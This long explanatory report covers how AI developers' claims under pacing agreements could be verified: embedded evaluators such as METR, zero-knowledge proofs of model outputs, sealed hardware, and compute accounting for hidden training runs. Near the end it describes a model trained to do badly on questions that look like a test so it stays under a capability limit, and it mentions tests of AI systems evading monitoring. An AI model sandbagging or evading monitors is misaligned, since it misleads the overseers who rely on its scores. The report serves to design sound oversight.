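METR now works inside two close rivals, which could be very useful for pacing. It could apply one definition of a finished training run to both companies and tell each whether the other was keeping its word. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote private reports first, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

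An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

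### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator also needs employees who will talk to it. METR's assessment at Anthropic relied on interviews to explain what the numbers meant. Employees can also tell an outside evaluator about documents it wouldn't otherwise know to request.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter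 that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, and both accounts may be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Colleagues who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less, whatever OpenAI intended. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by specifying in their agreements what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, and by promising not to punish staff who follow those rules. A rival deciding how far to trust the evaluator's report would want to know whether such rules existed.

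### Who checks the evaluator?

In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

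The November assessment gave this criticism some support. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Money is less of a problem, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and doesn't need Anthropic's fees. It does need access, which Anthropic can end. Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators, answer to a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss.

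METR's conduct so far suggests that it does not simply approve whatever it is shown. It has called evidence inadequate, corrected Anthropic's public wording and told readers how much information they were missing. However, in all three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described above, METR agreed that the risk was low. It would face a harder test if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic wanted to use it anyway.

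METR has also said that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, and a new group of colleagues set out what real audits would involve in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against relevant standards.

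The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, the highest, they verify continuously, using methods that would withstand attempts to deceive them. Brundage et al. recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels still need technical work, and the field needs many more auditors without a loss of quality.

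METR's assessment of Anthropic would probably fall in the lower half of this scale. It covered the company's whole research effort instead of one system, but it lasted eleven weeks and used records that Anthropic supplied. That may be enough to inform the public about a company that is trying to be honest. Verifying a pacing agreement would require more, because a developer that gains from breaking the agreement has a reason to deceive the auditor. The auditor would have to check the company's account against evidence the company could not edit, and the company would have to lack the power to dismiss the auditor.

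## How can a developer prove a claim about a model without revealing the model?

A developer can use cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, while keeping the model secret. For this narrow type of claim, the proof removes most of the need to trust the company's records or an evaluator. Without such a proof, false records can mislead an evaluator inside the company, and a rival who reads the evaluator's report has to trust the evaluator as well.

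Many useful claims are made up of facts like this. The claim "our new model scores 62% on this test" is a thousand of them added together. Another such claim is "the model you tested is the one our customers use". Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators cannot currently confirm this.

Simpler methods don't work for a secret model. A signed statement comes from the party that may be cheating, and rerunning the model requires a copy of its weights, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*.

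### Committing to a model

The developer starts by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes a file without revealing it. The simplest way to make one is with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to recover a file of weights from its string. So a developer that publishes the string can't later substitute another model without detection.

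After the developer commits to a model, the verifier chooses a test input and sends it to the developer. If the developer saw the input before committing, it could train a model on the answer, or test several versions and commit to the one with the most convenient score. The developer then runs the committed model on the input and returns the output with a proof.

A zero-knowledge proof must satisfy three conditions. Completeness means that an honest developer can produce a proof that an honest verifier will accept. Soundness protects the verifier by ensuring that a developer making a false claim has almost no chance of producing a proof that the verifier will accept. Zero knowledge, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines it, means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the developer keeps its secrets.

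The third condition, that the proof keep the model secret, is easy to overlook because a proof can be useful without it. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves a language model's output exactly, with proofs that take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. But each proof exposes parts of the calculation, so a company that used the system to serve a secret model would end up revealing the model. The system is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

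### Why checking takes less work than running the model

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, each with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. The ordinary way to check this takes 125 billion multiplications. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way that takes 75 million. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, computes B × r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C × r. If C contains an error, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided the verifier picks r from a large enough range.

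This check requires the verifier to see the tables, and some of them contain the weights. Modern systems avoid that with a procedure called sumcheck. The developer claims that the numbers in a table add up to a certain total. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the developer has to reduce its claim to one about a table half the size. A table of about a million entries shrinks to a single entry in 20 rounds, and a false total almost certainly leads to a false entry at the end. The verifier checks that entry against the commitment. The developer mixes random values into everything it sends so that the exchange doesn't reveal the weights.

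The two sides don't need to be online together. The developer can generate each "random" challenge by hashing everything it has written so far, which stops it from choosing its answers to suit the challenge. Anyone can check the resulting file later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge).

### Proving a benchmark score to a rival

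Imagine that two developers have agreed to pause if either has a model that scores above 80% on a test of AI research skills. Developer A says its new model scores 62%, and developer B doubts it.

1. A publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. B draws 1,000 multiple-choice questions at random from a large pool that both sides have approved, and sends them to A.
3. A runs the model and returns 1,000 answers, each with a proof.
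4. B checks the proofs, marks the answers and finds that 620 are correct.

B now knows the model's answer to each question and its score, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. B has not learned the weights or how A trained them. A has learned which questions B chose, so B shouldn't reuse them.

B could get its answer while learning less. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to combine proofs of many outputs into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score. B would see the total but not which questions the model got wrong, which might reveal A's weaknesses. In principle, A could prove only that the score was below 80% without revealing the exact score, which would suit close rivals.

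### How proofs became practical

The idea of using zero-knowledge proofs to verify claims about a model is several years older than any practical way to do so for large models. South and colleagues wanted to end the need to take developers' benchmark results at face value, while Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, worried that a service might secretly run a smaller model to save money. Both approaches keep the model's weights, or parameters, private, but producing proofs for large models remained extremely slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint in which a proof took 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters.

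*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Bing-Jyue Chen, a researcher at the University of Illinois, described two years of progress that made real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. In August 2026 the startup Attestable raised $20 million and said it had solved the problem. noze reports that Attestable's system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time, but that the company describes its speed measurements, made on a single H100 chip, as early results.

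Anthropic released its own system, FlashProve, in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists collaborators from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It presents such proofs as one possible tool for verifying compliance with pacing rules. The code is open source, so a rival can examine the program it would use to check Anthropic's claims.

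### How FlashProve works

FlashProve is a zkSNARK built from hash functions. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that it uses the BLAKE2 hash function and about 2,000 sumchecks per request. Many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Hash functions should withstand quantum attacks, which is useful if a proof has to remain convincing for decades.

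Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks one of 128 specialised parts, called experts, for each token, and one further expert always runs, so only about 17 billion parameters are active at a time. FlashProve proves only the calculations that the model performed. It also proves that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

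Before answering any requests, the developer encodes the weights and commits to them. This takes about 39 minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests. The weights take up 232 GB and the chip has 80 GB of memory, so the program loads them in sections from a host computer with about 290 GB of memory. A client downloads roughly 6.5 MB once, and then one proof for each request.

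The only earlier proof for Maverick came from an open-source system called VerInf. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese report on the technical paper, gives figures for both:

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's hardware | One DGX Spark | One H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Work proved | 1,000 tokens | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | About 223 seconds |
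| Size of proof | 93.6 GB | About 19 MB per request |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | About 17 seconds per request on 24 threads |

杨 puts the improvement at 5,500 times, which roughly matches these proving times per token. But part of that improvement came from the hardware, because a DGX Spark is a small desktop computer and much slower than an H100. The smaller proof is a clearer gain, because it is hard to send a rival 94 GB for every question.

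### Which tokens a proof covers

Anthropic's headline speed for FlashProve, about 110 tokens a second, counts every token in the 1,024-token window, almost all of which belonged to the prompt. 孙 explains that in the main test each proof checked only one output token, the one immediately after the prompt. FlashProve handled 24 requests in 223 seconds, so it checked one output token about every nine seconds.

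The researchers also tested a proof that checked every token of a reply, and found no measurable increase in proving time. When a language model processes a finished text, it predicts the next token at every position in one pass. The proof already covers that pass, so checking a longer reply mainly adds a comparison at each position. Counting only the reply tokens, the proving speed was about 39 tokens a second.

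One token per proof is enough for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter. But with a written answer, a dishonest service could use the committed model for the first token and a different model for the rest, so a verifier must insist on the version that checks the whole reply.

The proof also assumes that the model always chooses the token it scores highest, and it confirms that each checked token was the committed model's top choice. Most chat services instead pick at random among likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and the proofs in these tests could not verify those replies. Developers could easily turn off this randomness for a test, but not for all of their customers.

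Finally, the prompt and the reply together cannot exceed 1,024 tokens, or several hundred English words. That is enough for an exam question, but not for most computer programs or a long conversation.

### What the proofs cost

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much time on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, as running the model normally. According to 孙, the researchers compared FlashProve with only the time that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, needed to read the same prompts. The ratio was 72 in most runs and 94 when vLLM was under its heaviest load. vLLM ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100 GPUs, and the researchers adjusted for the number of chips.

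Proving every reply to every customer would be too expensive for a developer, but proving the answers to the benchmark in the earlier example would cost very little. If each question fits in one window, proving 1,000 answers takes about two and a half hours on one H100 and produces 19 GB of proofs. Checking the proofs one at a time, with 24 threads on each, takes almost five hours. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, only four seconds more than 24 threads take. A verifier with enough memory could therefore check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, and finish in about 15 minutes.

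Spot checks could make the method practical for ordinary traffic too. FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has replied, so a verifier can wait until the replies are fixed and then choose which ones the developer must prove. If the verifier picked one request in a thousand, proofs would add only 7 to 9% to the GPU time spent reading prompts. A service that used the wrong model for 5% of requests would have a 99.4% chance of failing at least one of 100 random checks. Customers or an auditor would need to keep their own records so that the service couldn't delete replies that would fail before the verifier chooses.

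The delay is a bigger problem for security than for pacing agreements. Before the proof arrives, a customer may act on a reply that an attacker altered, and a late proof can't recover leaked data. Under a pacing agreement, it rarely matters whether a rival learns of a breach within minutes or hours.

### What Anthropic formally verified

According to 杨, Claude wrote much of FlashProve, including code that people would struggle to check line by line. The team therefore stated the main guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. Human experts set six top-level statements covering completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, and Claude filled in the reasoning between them. Lean files make up about 95% of the published code.

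The release includes two programs for checking FlashProve's proofs, a fast one written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean. Pogorelec explains that the slow program has been proven in Lean to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two programs agreed on every proof the team tested, but the C++ program could still have a bug that only an unusual, deliberately malformed proof would expose. A cautious rival would therefore use the Lean program to check a claim on which a pause depended.

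Anthropic also warned that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match exactly. A person has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they match the paper's claims, because a computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it is the theorem people intended to prove.

The prover, the program that the developer runs, has not been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't let a false claim through, because the verifier's program checks the finished file however it was made. But a bug could leak information about the weights into the file. That risk falls mostly on the developer, which is one reason a company might hesitate to use FlashProve on its best model, even after a rival had accepted the system.

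Another reason is that FlashProve doesn't hide a model's architecture, such as its number of layers and how they fit together. Meta had already published Maverick's architecture, so the test revealed nothing new about it. But a frontier developer may consider its architecture one of its most valuable secrets.

### Does the proof cover the model that customers use?

Computers usually run language models with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of operations affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, but to 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Chips change the order to save time, so running a model twice on the same input can give slightly different numbers.

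Most proof systems need exact arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers took a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and converted it into a model that calculates with whole numbers. FlashProve proves what this converted model does, but Song objects that services normally run a different model. The two models' outputs diverge over long texts, and they may choose different words when the top two candidates are nearly tied. When that happens, an honest developer cannot prove that a genuine reply came from the model. The failure also reveals a little about the model, since whether a proof is possible depends on hidden numbers inside it.

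A developer can avoid the mismatch in a benchmark by using the whole-number version of the model for the entire test. But a crude conversion can make a model perform worse, which would help a developer trying to stay under a capability limit. The parties would have to agree on how to convert the model, and perhaps let an evaluator compare the converted model with the original.

Song, an independent researcher, published a different solution, FlashProve-Next, in the same month. It records the floating-point calculation as the model runs, then proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding error. It also supports random word choice and aims to hide more of the architecture. In tests on five models, the rounding checks accepted all of the roughly 3.8 million pieces of honest calculation they covered.

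With these checks at their default setting, a developer could get almost half of the calculation wrong in every reply and still pass. A service that sends the whole request to a cheaper model gets every piece wrong and has practically no chance of passing, because if at least half the pieces are wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss them is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Lowering the tolerated share of wrong pieces to a tenth requires 691 checks instead of 105 in each of three categories, and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

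FlashProve-Next is also at an earlier stage. One of its proofs took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not finished the argument that this faster version is zero-knowledge. For now, developers must choose between an exact proof about a converted copy of their model and an approximate proof about the model they actually run. The approximate proofs have been tested on much smaller models.

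### Running the audit inside a sealed processor

A developer can run the test inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed hardware in Schlegel and Sun's proposal, instead of proving every calculation. This hardware encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside. Its most useful feature here is attestation, a signed report of which program ran.

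In an audit, the developer and the auditor could agree on a test program that both have read. The developer then loads the encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions. The processor hashes the program, runs it, and signs the hash and the score with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compare the hash with that of the agreed program. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the score came from the agreed program.

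*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, which ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The system publishes the signed results in a public registry, so users can later check that the model they are using passed. The procedure works on an open model, but a frontier developer would risk far more by loading its own weights.

Sealed hardware is better suited to repeated tests than FlashProve because it keeps both the auditor's questions and the developer's weights hidden from the other side. With FlashProve, the developer must read the questions to answer them, and can then train its next model on them. With sealed hardware, an auditor could use the same questions for years and compare each new model with the last. The agreed program must release only the score, since any other output could leak the questions or the weights.

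Attestation should also add much less computation than proving billions of multiplications. The processor runs the model once and signs the result, so the additional work is mainly encrypting data. Attestation also does not limit a test to 1,024 tokens or require whole-number arithmetic.

Attestation requires everyone to trust the chip. Song points out that it depends on the manufacturer's secret keys, the software built into the chip, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Anyone who obtained a signing key could invent a score for a test that was never run. A flaw in the chip's isolation could also expose the weights, so a single failure might harm both the developer and those checking its claim.

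Physical security is a particular problem. Confidential computing usually protects a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. Here the owner may be the developer, which has a reason to cheat and could spend months examining the chip in private. The parties could put the machine in a neutral building with guards and cameras, but the developer would then have to send its weights there.

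Trusting the manufacturer is also harder between countries than between companies. A Chinese developer might doubt a report signed with an American company's key, and an American developer might worry that a government had obtained the keys. Song adds that current attestation works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. If Google built attestation into its TPUs, it would be using its own hardware to vouch for its own models.

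The two methods could offset each other's weaknesses. An auditor could run a long test in a sealed processor and ask for zero-knowledge proofs of a few random steps. If the developer had forged the signed report, these proofs could expose the forgery because they don't depend on the chip. Both methods would have to use the same arithmetic, which is awkward because FlashProve uses a whole-number copy of the model.

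### Which claims could developers prove now?

Proving pretraining loss may be the most promising use of FlashProve for pacing. An auditor could give OpenAI and Anthropic the same new text after they had committed to their models. Proofs of each model's loss on that text would replace the unverified figures that each company now reports on its own code. *zkLLMPoT* describes proofs that verify the output of a loss function, so the method is not limited to multiple-choice answers.

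A loss test would also make full use of FlashProve's speed, because every token in the text counts towards the score. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could cover 100,000 tokens in about 15 minutes, if calculating the loss added little work. The short context window would somewhat raise the loss of both companies' models. The proof would stop a developer from announcing a false number, but the developer could still train a model to have an artificially high loss, as the AI Futures Project feared.

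Developers could also prove that they had looked for flaws. 孙 describes a use that Anthropic proposed, in which a company proves that a named model spent at least a million tokens examining a software update and reported no flaw. This would be better than an unsupported claim that AI had reviewed the code. With the current limit, however, the million tokens would be split across about a thousand separate attempts, each too short for the model to study a large program.

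The same limit rules out most tests of whether an AI system can do research on its own or evade monitoring, which are the measures Anthropic's Kaplan wanted to add to loss. Such tests can last for hours and involve other software, and the proof would have to take that software's results as given. Even Attestable's 16,000 tokens would be too few for many of them. For now, a sealed processor or an embedded evaluator is a better way to run them.

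### A proven score can still mislead

A valid proof does not improve the test behind the claim. When OpenAI tested Claude in 2025, an automatic grader marked a lawful answer about choosing tenants as a failure. A zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that Claude wrote that answer, but the grade would still have been wrong. If a test's questions had leaked a year earlier and the model had memorised them, a proof would not reveal this either.

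A proof of a test score also cannot show that the score reflects the model's full ability. A developer that wants to stay below a limit could train a model to do badly on questions that look like a test, commit to that model, and give a valid proof of the low score. An evaluator with deeper access could look for hidden ability and then record the commitment of the model it had examined. Later proofs would show that the developer was still using that model, so a few weeks of study inside the company could support trust for months.

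A claim that a model is safe is even broader than a claim about its capability. A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests may comply with the next one if it is worded differently, and one that behaves well in conversation may act recklessly when it controls other software. Proofs can make the evidence from each test reliable, but people still have to decide how far to generalise from it.

The model a developer commits to may also not be its best. 杨 mentions the risk that a strong model could pass as a weaker one to escape regulation. If the strong model answers the requests, FlashProve should detect this, because the outputs won't match the commitment to the weaker model. But if a developer commits to its second-best model and uses it for everything the verifier can see, every proof will be genuine. Similarly, 孙 notes that proving a company's chips were answering requests doesn't rule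 out the possibility that the company was also training another model.

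## How can a developer prove that it has no hidden training runs?

Records can prove that a training run took place, but they cannot rule out another one that nobody recorded. A developer that says it has paused is claiming completeness, meaning that it has declared everything. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies a distinction from arms control. Inspectors check both that the declared chips are doing what their owner says (correctness) and that the owner has declared all of them (completeness).

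Large training runs need chips, and a developer can list its chips and report what they did each hour. The chip time it leaves unexplained is the most it could have used for a hidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) calls this compute accounting. The paper favors counting chips over tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space to find.

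Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It declares 4 million for training, 2.5 million for serving customers and 500,000 for repairs and idle time. That leaves 200,000 chip-hours unexplained. If a forbidden run would take 5 million, there is no room for one, provided that four things are true:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
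2. That work complied with the agreement.
3. The declared chips did nothing else.
4. The developer has no other chips.

Baker and colleagues build their framework on these four conditions, and point out that a cheating developer will fake whichever is easiest. If inspectors would catch a false training record 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the whole scheme would catch a cheat only about 20% of the time. Evaluators, zero-knowledge proofs and sealed processors mostly help with the second condition, and the other three need different tools.

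### Checking the training that a developer declares

A verifier could check a declared run by repeating it, but that would cost as much as the original. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed repeating only parts of it, and in 2023 Yonadav Shavit designed a scheme for monitoring large training runs on the same principle. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the model's starting weights and the order of its data with random numbers that the developer cannot choose.
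2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, and records the data it has used since the last one. It also commits to each checkpoint by publishing a hash.
3. The verifier picks some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

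The computer needs to report only pass or fail, so the verifier never sees the weights. Rounding may keep the two results from matching exactly, but Baker and colleagues note that in some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

If a developer falsifies d segments and the verifier checks a fraction f of all segments, each false segment goes unchecked with probability 1 − f, and the verifier catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^d. A verifier that checks 5% of segments has a 0.92 chance of catching a developer that falsified 50 and a 0.40 chance of catching one that falsified 10. If the developer falsifies 10 segments in each of four runs, the chance of catching it at least once is 0.87.

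Whether 0.40 is good enough depends on what the false segments hide. Ten segments out of 1,000 free only 1% of the run's computing power, which is little help in training a second model of similar size. But they might be enough to teach the model something forbidden from a small dataset. The formula also doesn't cover chips that the developer never declared, because the verifier never samples them.

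A developer could also join the records of two genuine runs and present them as one. Every segment would pass except the one containing the join, so a 5% sample of segments would catch the join only 5% of the time. To address this, a verifier can run a low-compute test on every segment, such as checking that the weights never jump abruptly.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied tricks of this kind in 2023. One of their tests uses the fact that a model retains its most recent training data best. If a checkpoint shows no sign of recent training on the text that the developer declared, the declaration is probably false. They also showed that the random data order in step 1 defeats any trick that depends on a carefully arranged data sequence.

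These tests can still miss some attacks. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that contains the finished weights, disguised as data, and copies them into place. Rerunning that code would reproduce the next checkpoint perfectly, so the verifier has to inspect the code too. They also warn that the experiments so far are limited and that someone may invent an untested attack.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. The model produces much of its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generates the data instead, but this is harder. Anthropic's Kaplan thinks developers would put their effort into reinforcement learning if an agreement limited only pretraining.

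### Accounting for the rest of the time on known chips

Even if every declared segment is genuine, the developer may have exaggerated how much chip time it took. It could claim 4 million chip-hours for a run that needed 3 million and use the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as declaring the same job twice or padding the code with calculations that the chips never perform.

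The hours a chip has run are a poor measure of how much work it has done, because it may run at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its rated speed. The verifier therefore has to estimate how fast an honest operator would have done the declared work. It can then look for jobs that seem too slow, power use that seems too high, or electrical patterns that don't fit the declared work.

Monitoring a chip's electrical current has detected hidden training in a small-scale test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitoring program learned only the patterns of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and flagged anything different. On the test day it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary text generation,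 some only five seconds long, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson compares this with two other studies from 2026, in which programs learned from examples of both training and permitted work. They identified training correctly 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary tests. But when an operator disguised a light form of fine-tuning by mixing it with other work, which the programs had not seen before, detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other, where a second test brought it back to at least 98%. A monitor that learns only from permitted work doesn't need examples of the disguise.

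However, the monitor must learn from recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson's monitor set its alarm level using 340 five-second windows of such work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to them, the monitor stopped detecting one type of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Testing it with openly declared training didn't reveal the fault, because the monitor still detected that kind. So the verifier must control what the chip runs while the monitor is learning, which is when the operator has the most reason to interfere.

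The test also used a tiny model on one chip, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine signals from many chips before triggering an inspection.

Chips that train a model together must exchange data, so a verifier could monitor the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

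Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects that test verification in conditions closer to those of real data centres. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs racks of H100s on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Lucid's project is probably the more informative for now, because most published evidence comes from researchers testing their own systems.

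A verifier could also make forbidden training difficult instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast internal connections but an outside connection that could carry little more than text. The group could serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run, which requires sending huge weight updates between groups.

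The limit would be less effective against reinforcement learning, much of which consists of generating attempts at a task. From outside, this looks like serving customers. A developer could generate the attempts, which are text, on chips it had declared for serving customers, then send them to a smaller site that updated the weights. The verifier would need to know who requested the text, as well as what kind of work the chips were doing.

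### Finding chips that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. A registry would record each chip when it leaves the factory and each later change of owner. Inspectors would visit a random sample to confirm that the chips were where the registry listed them. Chips could also report their own locations by answering timed signals from servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers.

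The registry would have to cover far more than the AI companies' own chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that computing power equal to about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million of that. A developer might be able to break an agreement without building anything, by renting chips through a company that nobody was watching.

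Electricity use could reveal chips missing from the registry. Parshall considers a network of small hidden sites, each with 16 H100s, which share one training run and exchange updates only occasionally. Including cooling, each site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households use. Ordinary businesses use much less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had electricity use nearly as steady as a training site's.

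Utilities have experience detecting hidden electricity use. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they operated about 4,000 sites of roughly this size. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. However, this comparison only reveals stolen power, so it would miss a hidden training site that paid its bills.

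A more careful cheat would hide the chips in a business that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips to avoid suspicion. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts, and the number of visits depends on how many parts the cheat has split the run into.

Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 20,000 H100s two years, on generous assumptions about their efficiency. Housed together, the chips would draw 32 megawatts, and only about 50 American industrial sites are large enough to hide that. Split into groups of 16, they would need 1,250 sites. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use as much power as one such group. Even if all of them were possible hosts, inspectors choosing at random would need only about 2,300 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one site.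 Finding one would prove that someone had broken the agreement, though it would not stop the run. In many scenarios, Parshall's own estimates are higher, at around 30,000 visits, which is about how many workplace safety inspections the US government carries out each year.

People may notice a hidden training run that the meters miss. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A hidden project could use far fewer people, but any of them could report it, accidentally reveal it in an interview or attract the attention of an intelligence agency. Hiding a site can also add witnesses. Baker and colleagues observe that a data centre under the sea would be hidden from satellites, but only a few companies know how to build one, and their employees would know about it.

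This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer researchers will have to keep a hidden run secret. Construction workers, electricians and chip suppliers may become more useful sources than engineers.

### Is a run of 10²⁶ operations large enough to notice?

Compute accounting depends on dangerous training runs being large. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act applies extra duties above 10²⁵. In December 2026, McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶. This affects whether compute accounting can work, not just where to set the threshold. 机器之心 reports that many of the models took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. The post calls the figure "really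 bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute.

At the efficiency Parshall assumes, 10²⁶ operations take 4,000 chip-years, meaning 4,000 H100s for one year or 2,000 for two. Real runs are less efficient and would need more. But even several times this amount is easy to lose:

- **In a hidden data centre,** 2,000 H100s would draw about 3 megawatts. Parshall says satellites can readily detect sites above about 10.
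- **In a registry,** an error of 0.1% in the world total would leave out 16,000 H100s, enough to finish the run in three months.
- **In a declared data centre,** a million H100s could finish the run in a day and a half. If a developer that size could not explain 5% of its chips' time over a year, the gap would have room for 12 such runs.

The last figure is the most troubling for an agreement between large developers. Baker and colleagues say that external sensors suit agreements that can accept a fairly small fraction of undeclared use, but a developer with a million chips could now train most of this year's Claude models with such a fraction.

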